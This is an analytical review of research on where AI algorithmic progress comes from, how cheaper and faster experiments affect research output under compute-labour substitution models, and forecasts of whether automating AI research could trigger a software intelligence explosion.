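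Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the gain in algorithmic efficiency between 2012 and 2023, which the rate in Ho's 2024 study implies was about 22,000-fold. They first ran *ablations*, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time, on a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They measured how much more compute the network then needed to predict text equally well.

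Most single changes, such as a different way of encoding word order, improved training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together with the switch from the LSTM, the type of network that transformers replaced, they made training 7.9 times as efficient. Multiplying the separate gains would give a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. The total stayed under 100-fold even with generous estimates from other research for better data and other untested changes.

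The team then trained LSTMs and transformers in a range of sizes and fitted the results to

loss − 1.9 = A × (compute)^(−α)

The loss measures errors in predicting text, and 1.9 is the part that no model can remove. The exponent α, the rate at which the rest shrinks as compute grows, was 0.067 for LSTMs and 0.093 for transformers. A transformer trained with about 10^15 operations matched an LSTM with 7.9 times as much compute, and one trained with about 3 × 10^16 matched an LSTM with 29 times as much. The first version of the paper put these gains at 6.3 and 26, and commentators often quote those earlier figures. The fitted exponents imply that the advantage grows about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

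Most other changes helped about equally at every size tested. A transformer without the improvements made after 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, almost the same as a modern one. The one other change that helped more at large scale was in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In an influential 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model. The "Chinchilla" paper of 2022 showed that model and data should grow together, and correcting the mistake saved more compute in larger runs.

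Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical size for a notable model in 2023. At that scale, the total efficiency gain since 2012 was about 3,360-fold. The transformer contributed a factor of 352, the Chinchilla correction 3.7, and everything else combined 2.6.

If this is right, developers gained efficiency mainly by training larger transformers rather than by regularly inventing new methods. If a company trained the same transformer each year with more compute, the transformer's efficiency advantage over the LSTM would grow every year, even though the algorithm stayed the same. In the paper's example, a series of models improves by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. Algorithmic progress would therefore slow if compute stopped growing.

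Small experiments would also have benefited much less than large ones. The paper estimates a gain of perhaps 20-fold at 10^16 operations, which a current GPU can perform in under a minute. That is less than its estimate of 32-fold for ten years of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Methods like the transformer are also harder to recognize in small experiments, because most of their advantage appears only at larger scales.

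The estimate's weak point is how far it extrapolates. The LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, so the team extended its curves by about five orders of magnitude. When the team made the difference between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger and held the measured result at 10^16 operations fixed, the total ranged from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML still gives 6,930-fold, about twice the revised figure. LSTMs might also have scaled better if researchers had tuned them for as many years as they have tuned transformers.

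Anson Ho adds that models improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain this, but improvements that depend on increasing scale cannot easily do so.

### Better data

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argues that most of what researchers call algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Early language models learned from barely filtered web pages. Developers now select text carefully, pay experts to write more, and have existing models generate examples of the skills they want. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including tasks for reinforcement learning.

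Millidge extends the argument to reinforcement learning. Algorithms improved, but better pre-training also let models solve some of their practice problems from the start, which gave them rewards to learn from.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose one published recipe for building and training a model and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, with up to 10^19 operations per run, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one.

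Patel and Han describe the gains from the new recipe and the new data as mostly independent, because adding up their separate effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains overlapped. Together they raised efficiency by 57% a year, or about 15-fold over six years, rather than the 44-fold (12 × 3.7) expected from independent gains. The 57% figure is about half the yearly rate in Ho's 2024 study.

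Larger runs could change the balance. A small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, so careful filtering helps it more than it would help a large one. Patel and Han think that better recipes mainly helped by making large runs possible, because they prevented numerical breakdowns and memory shortages. Tests on small models do not measure that benefit. Their benchmarks also consist mostly of multiple-choice questions in English prose, which favours some collections of text over others.

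The source of the gains matters for the pace of research because teams can often test data in short runs, by training small models on two versions of a dataset and comparing the scores. Faster experiments or automated researchers could therefore speed up this kind of progress. But most of the collections Patel and Han compared are selections from the same archive of web pages, and there is a limit to how much developers can gain by filtering a fixed archive.

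### What researchers have measured for reinforcement learning

None of these estimates fully covers reinforcement learning of language models. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use after pre-training, and without that number outsiders can't identify the models that used the least compute or fit a formula. Anson Ho's collection of estimates includes only one yearly rate for post-training, a threefold rate from Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic called it an informal estimate and gave no reasoning for it.

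In August 2025, Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated the gain from one large step by comparing conventional models with the first reasoning models, which were trained to work through problems at length before answering. On some mathematics and science benchmarks, the change improved results about as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares this to the gain from the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. However, the estimate covers a single jump and does not show how fast reinforcement learning has improved since. Reasoning models also cost considerably more to run, because they write much longer answers.

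Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Companies also put far more compute into reinforcement learning over this period, so the faster rise does not measure efficiency.

A single multiplier may not suit efficiency gains in reinforcement learning. In the ScaleRL study, a precision fix raised the ceiling on scores from 52% to 61%. The old method could not have reached 55% with any amount of compute, so the efficiency gain at that score is infinite, while at any score below 52% it is finite. An average rate of progress would therefore depend heavily on the score that researchers chose.

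### Faster chips, cheaper chips and more chips

Hardware is easier to measure because manufacturers publish their chips' performance and analysts can estimate the prices. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It hardly rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation.

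Performance per chip has improved faster than performance per dollar because chips have also become more expensive. NVIDIA's GB300 has about 200 times the peak performance of the P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after adjusting for inflation. Energy efficiency has grown about as fast as performance per dollar, at 40% per year for leading machine-learning hardware (Rahman, 2024, *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*).

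These trends affect an experiment differently. Take a run that needs ten hours on eight rented chips:

| Change | Run time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Chips twice as fast at twice the price | 5 hours | The same |
| Equally fast chips at half the price | 10 hours | Half |
| Sixteen of the half-price chips | 5 hours at best | Half at best |
| Equally fast chips that use half the power | 10 hours | Less for electricity |
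| A method that needs half the operations | About 5 hours | About half |

Faster chips and more efficient methods can shorten a run even if the team uses no more chips than before. Cheaper chips shorten it only if the team uses more of them, and beyond the critical batch size, extra chips add to the cost but save little time. Chips that use less power also help, by letting a company run more of them in a data centre with a fixed supply of electricity.

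A run rarely speeds up as much as a chip's peak performance suggests, because reading memory and waiting for tools also take time. A more efficient method can also yield a smaller speedup than the last row of the table shows. For example, if it halves the batch size but needs just as many updates, some chips may sit idle for longer.

Most of the growth in training compute has come from higher spending. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year. This increase, multiplied by the 1.5-fold yearly gain in performance per dollar, roughly accounts for the fivefold yearly growth in compute. A laboratory with a constant budget would get only the 1.5-fold gain, plus any algorithmic progress.

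The total supply of computing power is also growing quickly. The combined performance of the AI chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's sales and price figures imply that the chips sold from 2023 to 2025 had the combined peak performance of about 22 million H100s, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2023, and that chips sold in 2025 provided about 70% of it. Some of the chips counted were not yet running. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s, and a site that size takes about two years to build.

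## How much more research a cheaper experiment buys

If a laboratory's experiments cost a tenth as much, it can run ten times as many on the same budget. Its research output grows by less than that, because the same people still have to design the experiments and interpret the results. A standard economic formula gives roughly two to three times as much research. The true figure depends on how well extra experiments can make up for scarce researchers, and on whether small experiments can replace large ones.

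### Two inputs to research

Let K be the number of experiments a laboratory runs in a year, and L the amount of labour, meaning the thinking and coding that people or AI agents do. Economists often combine two such inputs in the formula

Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of research. K, L and Y all start at 1, so Y = 2 means research twice as fast as today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, is the importance of experiments relative to labour. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other, and the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − ρ).

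At ρ = 0, the formula becomes K^α × L^(1 − α), the form Kwa used for code and other work. Extra experiments then help less and less but never stop helping. If ρ is below zero, the inputs are *complements*, and more of one has limited use without more of the other. A researcher given ever more experiments would eventually have no time to read the results, so the pace of research has a ceiling.

Suppose labour stays fixed and both inputs have equal weight (α = 0.5). At ρ = −1, ten times as many experiments give 1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5), or about 1.8 times the pace. Other values give:

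| ρ | Elasticity of substitution | Twice as many experiments | Ten times | A hundred times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 10 | No ceiling |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.40 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |

The value of ρ hardly matters when the number of experiments doubles. A pipeline that halved the GPU-hours of every experiment would make research about 1.4 times as fast in all four rows. If reinforcement learning takes only half of a laboratory's experiment compute, and the pipeline doesn't speed up the other half, the laboratory can run 1.5 times as many experiments, and research becomes about 1.2 times as fast.

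Only a gain in compute efficiency raises K, so using more GPUs to finish a run sooner does not raise it. The formula also leaves out how long each experiment takes, so it does not include the benefit of having a result in time to plan the next run.

Cheaper experiments speed up research more when labour is plentiful. If AI had already made researchers 2.5 times as productive, Kwa's best guess for Anthropic, then at ρ = −0.4 ten times as many experiments would make research 3.0 times as fast, compared with 2.4 times without that gain. If labour were unlimited and the number of experiments stayed fixed, research could become at most 32 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and about 6 times as fast at −0.4. These ceilings match those in the table because the formula gives labour and experiments equal weight. They rise in proportion to the number of experiments, so ten times as many would lift the ceiling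 at −0.4 from 5.7 to 57.

### Would a shortage of compute cap progress?

The case of unlimited labour matters because AI may take over AI research while the supply of chips grows much more slowly. If better software alone could then keep accelerating progress, this would be a *software intelligence explosion*. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues this is unlikely, because automated researchers would run short of compute for experiments.

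Epoch AI acknowledges that it had no good estimate of the elasticity of substitution for AI research. It instead used Oberfield and Raval's 2014 estimate of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. With that value, Epoch AI argues, an acceleration would die out before software became ten times as efficient.

It also offers two pieces of evidence from research itself. First, among the kinds of software it compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This suggests that experiments matter, but it doesn't show whether more labour could have replaced them. Second, programming libraries and early AI coding tools had already automated much of researchers' work without any dramatic acceleration. The second piece of evidence is now dated, given the speedup Anthropic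 has since reported.

In his reply, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson points out that a ρ of −0.4 implies that trillions of superintelligent researchers could make progress only about six times as fast. He finds any ceiling below 10 times implausible and has doubts about one below 30. With so much labour, a laboratory could choose its experiments more carefully, stop the bad ones early, tune every piece of its software and run smaller experiments, an option that has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory.

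Davidson therefore puts ρ between −0.2 and 0, which is a judgement about what researchers could do rather than a measurement. He also notes that most economic estimates cover short periods, in which a factory that adds workers still has the same machines and uses them the same way. Over longer periods, firms reorganize around whatever input is abundant, and estimates of ρ are closer to zero. AI researchers that think quickly might reorganize their work within weeks.

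Davidson also objects that the formula should use the number of experiments as an input rather than compute, because researchers need compute to run experiments. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments of a given capability and twice as many AI researchers. The number of experiments, unlike the supply of chips, is then not fixed, so it doesn't create a ceiling. Both inputs double, and the pace of research doubles whatever the value of ρ.

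This holds only if training models and generating text with them become more efficient together. Experiments mostly involve training, while AI systems that do research are already trained and generate text, so a method that speeds up one may do little for the other. If training became no more efficient, the ceiling would remain.

### Do only large experiments count?

A sceptic can reply that small experiments teach researchers little about large models. On this view, progress is limited by the number of *near-frontier experiments*, those at least a sizeable fraction as large as the biggest training runs of the time, and efficiency gains do not increase that number.

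Suppose a laboratory uses 10^26 operations for its largest training run and has another 10^26 for experiments. It can run 100 experiments, each 1% the size of its largest run. It then finds a training method that is ten times as efficient. If it only wants to match its old model, its largest run shrinks to 10^25 operations and a 1% experiment to 10^23, so it can run 1,000 experiments. If it instead uses the full 10^26 operations to train a better model, a 1% experiment still takes 10^24 operations, and it can still run only 100.

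The sceptic's answer therefore assumes that companies put their efficiency gains into larger effective runs. Companies have mostly done this, as the growth in training compute and run length shows. But a company could keep its largest model at the same capability for a year and use the saved compute for experiments.

Some evidence suggests that how well an idea works depends on the size of the model. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. Ho adds that training a model as weak as GPT-2 to reason would probably have been a waste of time, though reasoning training became very important for larger models. Similarly, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale.

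One of Davidson's two replies is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that are an ever smaller fraction of the largest run. If experiments at 0.1% of full size became as informative as those at 1% are now, the laboratory could run ten times as many useful ones. Better prediction would therefore have the same effect as cheaper compute. So far, successful predictions for language models have mostly been for runs with a few times as much compute as the experiments, while those for video games have reached 100 times as much. Researchers have not yet shown that they can keep extending this range as models grow.

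The other reply is historical. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If a lack of such experiments were a bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but Davidson sees no sign that it did.

The growth rates are consistent with near-frontier experiments becoming scarcer. The compute used for the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, while Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite growth of about 3.3-fold a year for AI chips in total. If both rates held for five years, the world could run only an eighth as many near-frontier experiments as at the start. With perfect complements, progress would then be eight times slower, and people would probably have noticed so large a slowdown.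 With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, progress would be at least 29% slower, however many researchers companies hired.

Nobody has measured algorithmic progress well enough to rule out a slowdown of 29%. Ho's range for the current rate is 2-fold to 50-fold a year, and some of the measured gain may come from larger runs rather than new findings. The historical record is therefore evidence against an extreme version of the sceptic's view, but it gives little evidence about a moderate one.

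The world total may also be the wrong thing to count, because a single company can increase its experiments in step with its largest runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. The other 90% was enough for up to 900 experiments, each using 1% as much compute as all the final runs combined, though some of that 90% went to other things.

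Ho suggests that a shortage of compute may limit improvements in data, such as better reinforcement-learning environments, less than improvements in algorithms. He still leans towards thinking bottlenecks are strong, and puts the chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year at about 15%. Davidson, using a similar definition, put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, so the two disagree more about the argument than about the likely outcome.

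### Four companies and two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to replace the number from manufacturing with one from AI companies. They collected figures on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. This gave them 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

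Their method relies on prices. If compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company that can easily replace labour with compute will buy a lot more compute per employee. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, from

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

Here K is research compute, H the number of employees, w the wage and r the price of compute. If σ is 1, doubling wages relative to compute prices doubles the compute per employee, and the share of the budget that goes to compute stays the same. As compute gets cheaper, that share rises if σ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1.

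The estimated elasticity was 2.58, so the same doubling raises compute per employee about sixfold. Compute and labour would then be good substitutes, and a shortage of compute would not cap progress. But when Whitfill and Wu replaced total research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make the two inputs perfect complements.

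The results differ because, relative to wages, operations became much cheaper while near-frontier experiments became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as the price of an operation fell, as they would if compute could replace labour. But the largest runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose. If an operation costs a tenth as much and the largest run grows a hundredfold, an experiment at 1% of that run's size costs ten times as much. That companies spent a growing share on compute even as these experiments became more expensive suggests that labour could not easily replace them.

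With equal weights and fixed labour, a tenfold rise in the number of experiments would make research 4.6 times as fast if the elasticity is 2.58, but no faster if it is zero. Researchers therefore cannot use the data to narrow down the value of a cheaper experiment until they know which kind of experiment matters for progress.

Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Data used | σ with total research compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
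|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. However, calculating the price of compute differently lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is just below 1 and so implies that compute and labour are complements. The evidence that compute can easily replace labour therefore depends on a debatable choice about how to calculate that price.

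The near-frontier estimate has a more basic problem. Companies rarely publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one-third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. They calculate the number of near-frontier experiments by dividing research compute by training compute and multiplying by a constant for how far researchers can extrapolate. With a fixed ratio, this number is the same throughout the data, even though the estimate is meant to measure the effect of changing it. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the result could be badly wrong for this reason.

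The one-third ratio also fits poorly with the estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute went to final runs, though the two may define training differently. A ratio that changed as companies grew would bias the elasticity, though an error that was the same every year would not.

Other inputs are also rough. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu filled gaps in the wage data from job advertisements and salary websites. They also had to guess which GPUs each company used. Companies choose their staff and compute at the same time, so another factor, such as better research tools, may have affected both.

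Whitfill and Wu do not settle on either version. The version that uses total compute has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for training compute should not have changed the answer. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

Forecasters have had to keep borrowing elasticities meant for other purposes. Tadepalli reports that models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, and adopts 0.61 for October 2026 calculations. With equal weights, that value implies that ten times as many experiments would make research 2.1 times as fast. But in Tadepalli's model, which leaves out experiment compute, the elasticity measures how well one research task can replace another.

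### Problems with the formula

Even with better estimates of ρ, the formula could give the wrong answer. It describes research at a single moment, but a forecast over several years also needs to include how findings make later experiments cheaper and how new findings get harder to make. The formula also sets no limit on how many researchers can usefully work in parallel, so Trammell's ceiling would have to be added.

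Forecasters also apply it far outside the range of the data. According to Davidson, studies of other industries typically compare cases in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two. An explosion in AI labour could change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. As the table of gains shows, values of ρ that are almost impossible to tell apart after a doubling lead to very different ceilings.

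Labour in the formula is a single quantity, so enough mediocre researchers can replace any number of excellent ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. The median guess was a factor of six, slightly more than unlimited ordinary labour could achieve at equal weights and a ρ of −0.4. The guesses may be too high, but they suggest that better researchers get more out of each experiment, which the formula cannot represent.

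The weight α deserves as much attention as ρ. Equal weights amount to assuming that neither input is especially scarce today. Imagine a company with OpenAI's computing power and one employee. With equal weights and a ρ of −0.4, no number of new colleagues could make it more than 5.7 times as fast, which is absurd. For such a company, labour would need a much larger weight. At the same ρ, the results vary widely with the weight of experiments:

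| Weight of experiments today | Ten times as many experiments, same labour | Unlimited labour, same experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 times as fast | 316 times as fast |
| 50% | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Two-thirds | 3.6 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 7.0 | 1.3 |

What companies spend on compute and labour suggests how much weight each should get. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, each input's weight equals its share of spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would leave roughly two-thirds for compute. If so, cheaper experiments are worth more than equal weights suggest, and extra labour is worth less. But companies may misjudge what they need, and compute spending includes final training runs as well as experiments.

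### Experiments on research itself

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that further analysis of such patchy records would add little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. One proposal is to randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much they improve their algorithms. Random assignment matters because companies normally give the most compute to their most promising projects, which might have done well anyway.

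Cunningham and colleagues propose randomly varying labour as well as compute, which would show directly whether the two are complements. At ρ = 0 and equal weights, ten times the compute makes a team 3.2 times as fast, regardless of how much labour it has. At ρ = −1, the same increase makes an ordinary team 1.8 times as fast, but a team with ten times the labour 5.5 times as fast. Hiring that many people for a trial would be very expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the labour.

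The test in which Codex wrote papers with eight fast GPUs instead of one slow one was a small trial of this kind. The papers got no better, as the formula predicts when labour, here the ability to design experiments, is the scarce input. But the test covered only one level of labour, and the result may differ for stronger agents or for people.

A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both. Their answers could be used to estimate the weights roughly, but not to learn much about ρ. Doubling compute yields a gain of 41% at ρ = 0 and 33% at ρ = −1, and few managers could tell these apart. The gains would differ more with ten times the compute, but managers would have less experience to base their answers on.

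Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how well algorithms discovered in small runs work in large ones. This would address the dispute over near-frontier experiments, which surveys of budgets cannot settle. Another proposed set of experiments would control the training data and the algorithm separately to find out how much progress comes from data. Patel and Han have since done this for pre-training, but only with small models. A test at the largest scale would need as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a handful of companies could do it.

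## What faster experiments imply for forecasts of AI capabilities

If faster experiments produce more findings that hold at full scale, AI capabilities should improve sooner. How much sooner depends on whether the benefit is a one-time gain, a lasting increase in the rate of progress, or a gain that leads to further gains. A single halving of experiment run time would probably bring later capabilities forward by only weeks or months. Continually accelerating progress would require AI systems to do most of the research, and current estimates suggest that such acceleration is borderline possible.

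### A jump, a faster pace or an acceleration

If a training method becomes twice as efficient and a company uses it for its next large model, the model is about as good as if the company had doubled its compute. Suppose training compute grows fivefold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year. Effective compute then doubles roughly every three months, so the company has its model three months early. This is a one-off jump, because progress then continues at the old rate. The jump is smaller if only the reinforcement-learning stage became more efficient.

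The method also makes experiments cheaper, so the company learns more each month. Suppose this makes research permanently 20% more productive, while staff numbers keep growing about 2.4-fold a year, the rate Tadepalli uses for the leading laboratories. Software improves faster at first. But later improvements take more research than earlier ones, so progress depends on the total amount of research done so far. That total gradually approaches 1.2 times what it would otherwise have been. With staff growing this fast, the laboratories end up two and a half months ahead of where they would have been, and progress at the old rate.

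A rise in the rate of progress lasts only if research keeps getting more productive. If faster experiments raised research productivity by a further 20% every year, software would keep improving about a fifth faster than before. Acceleration would sustain itself only if better software increased the research effort, which could happen if AI systems did the research.

Forecasts that extend past trends already include some of the effect of faster experiments. Engineers were making training faster while researchers were measuring algorithmic progress, so ordinary speedups are part of the trend. A forecaster should adjust only for speedups that are larger or more frequent than in the past.

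### Returns to software research

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson study the self-sustaining case in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They imagine AI that can do all the work of a company's researchers, on a fixed stock of chips. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, which speeds up research. But the easiest improvements come first, which slows it down. The *returns to software research*, r, measure which effect is stronger:

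r = doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort

Each time efficiency doubles, twice as many AI researchers can work, but the next doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. It therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long. At r = 1 this factor is exactly 1, so progress continues at a steady rate. Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before, and above 1, each takes less time. If the first doubling takes 100 days, the next ones take:

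| Doubling | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 days | 100 days | 100 days |
| Second | 119 | 100 | 89 |
| Third | 141 | 100 | 79 |
| Fourth | 168 | 100 | 71 |
| Fifth | 200 | 100 | 63 |
| All five | 728 | 500 | 402 |

Progress can be very fast for a while even if it eventually fades. At r = 0.8, for example, software becomes 32 times as efficient in two years.

A one-off speedup of experiments does not change r. If it made research 1.4 times as fast, all the times in the table would shrink by 29%, but at r = 0.8 each doubling would still take longer than the last. A single speedup could therefore make an explosion arrive sooner, but it could not cause one if r is too low for one to happen otherwise.

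Researchers estimate r by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson cite Epoch AI's central estimates of 1.4 for image recognition and 0.8 for computer chess. The estimate for reinforcement learning is 1.6, but it is based on sample efficiency rather than compute efficiency. Tadepalli lists a newer estimate of about 1.9 for language models, with a range from 1.1 to 3.2.

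Eth and Davidson's best guess for current AI research is between 1 and 4. This is higher than most of the measured values because they used their judgement to adjust for gains from fine-tuning and from entirely new capabilities, which the measurements leave out. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case with fixed hardware, because researchers in the historical data had more compute for experiments every year, and some of the progress may have depended on it.

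If the largest algorithmic gains appear only in large experiments, a laboratory with fixed hardware would find fewer of them. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a team at the University of Chicago sorted past improvements into those that help at any scale and those that help only in large models. Three improvements of the first kind together made a small model about 3.5 times as efficient to train. The transformer, which the team put in the second group, made training 10 to 50 times as efficient at large scale. The team estimated that improvements of the second kind account for perhaps 99% of the total gain. That figure is rough because the team based much of the sorting on published papers and ran its own tests only on a small model.

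Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) calculate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if AI did all AI research, r stayed within the higher estimates of 1.2 to 1.9, and nothing else slowed it down. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

However, a measured r above 1 does not establish that acceleration would continue. Ord points out that returns measured over a limited period cannot show what happens later, when the remaining improvements may be much harder to find. Progress also doesn't have to keep accelerating to cause problems, since a steady tenfold speedup would bring a decade of progress at today's rate every year.

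### Two conditions instead of one

Using a single value of r, like using the two-input formula, means assuming that researchers are interchangeable. Tadepalli finds this implausible because no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of the researcher who led the development of the first GPT models. Tadepalli's October 2026 model therefore separates two kinds of progress. *Capability* is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and *efficiency* is how much research AI does on those tasks with a given amount of compute.

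Acceleration can sustain itself only if AI improves in both efficiency and capability. Without capability gains, a growing number of AI systems finish their share of the research and wait for people to do the remaining tasks. Efficiency gains are needed too, because otherwise a fixed amount of AI labour is spread over more and more tasks. Tadepalli calculates a return similar to r for each kind of progress, and both returns must exceed 1.

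For efficiency, the calculation is

(yearly growth in efficiency) / (yearly growth in research effort) = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

These are logarithmic growth rates, equivalent to rises of about 2.5-fold and 2.4-fold a year, so efficiency is growing only slightly faster than the condition requires.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that AI completes half the time. The time horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to software. The model assumes that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. These figures give a central value of 3.45, well above the threshold.

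These inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from their plausible ranges. The efficiency condition held in 56% of draws, the capability condition in 85%, and both in 49%. Tadepalli warns against reading 49% as the probability of an explosion, because the figure depends on ranges chosen to cover the published evidence.

The rate of efficiency progress alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while the other five inputs together account for 24%. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress led to self-sustaining acceleration, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Better data on this rate would therefore improve the forecast most. Three of the four estimates Tadepalli combined are between 0.92 and 1.17 a year. The fourth, which excludes gains that depend on scale, is 0.09.

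The model has two limits as a guide to the effect of faster experiments. First, its efficiency condition mainly concerns the cost of running AI researchers, not of training models, so a new simulator or a better training pipeline counts only if it also leads to AI that is cheaper to run. Second, as Tadepalli stresses, the model leaves out compute for experiments. A shortage of that compute could prevent acceleration even in draws that meet both conditions, and experiments that need less compute would ease the shortage. The 49% reflects neither effect.

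### Throughput and taste

The AI Futures Model, presented in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), gives experiments a direct role. Earlier forecasting models by Davidson and Epoch AI split AI research into many tasks and estimated how much effective compute would take automation from 20% of them to 100%. The AI Futures Model also calculates

research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

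*Experiment throughput* is how many experiments a company gets through, which depends on coding as well as compute. *Research taste* is skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. Software efficiency S then improves at the rate

S^(1 − β) × research effort

Here β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0.5, for example, software that has become four times as efficient improves half as fast in percentage terms, unless research effort grows.

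Because the model multiplies taste by throughput, doubling either one doubles research effort. Halving run time doubles research effort only if the company completes twice as many useful experiments, so a forecaster cannot infer throughput from a company's chip count.

In the model, AI's research taste improves with effective compute. Companies replace researchers whose taste is worse than the AI's, so average taste rises slowly at first and faster once AI surpasses most of the staff. The model may leave out a benefit of faster experiments. If people develop judgement by seeing how their ideas turn out, a researcher who sees ten results a week should improve faster than one who sees only one. Faster experiments would then raise taste as well as throughput. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

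### What researchers and forecasters expect

In March 2024, researchers interviewed five current and former employees of leading AI companies for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025). The interviewees imagined a company that replaces every employee with 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, while its compute for experiments keeps growing at the usual rate. Most said the main limit would be how long experiments take to run.

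The interviewees thought 900 times as much thinking might make progress 2 to 20 times as fast. One expected ten years of progress to take four or five, while another expected 60 years of progress to take three. They disagreed just as widely about the effect of running experiments at the smallest useful scale. One thought this would make the experimental part of a project 5% faster, another 15–20% faster, and a third ten times as fast.

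These answers also imply different benefits from faster experiments. In the two-input model with equal weights, someone who expects 900 times as much labour only to double the pace of progress must think experiments are the scarce input. Running ten times as many experiments at the automated company, which already has that extra labour, would then make progress almost ten times as fast. For someone who expects the labour to speed up progress twentyfold, the same increase in experiments would make it about four times as fast. People who doubt that AI researchers alone can speed up progress much should therefore expect more from faster experiments. But the answers come from five people found through the interviewers' professional contacts, too few to show what the field believes.

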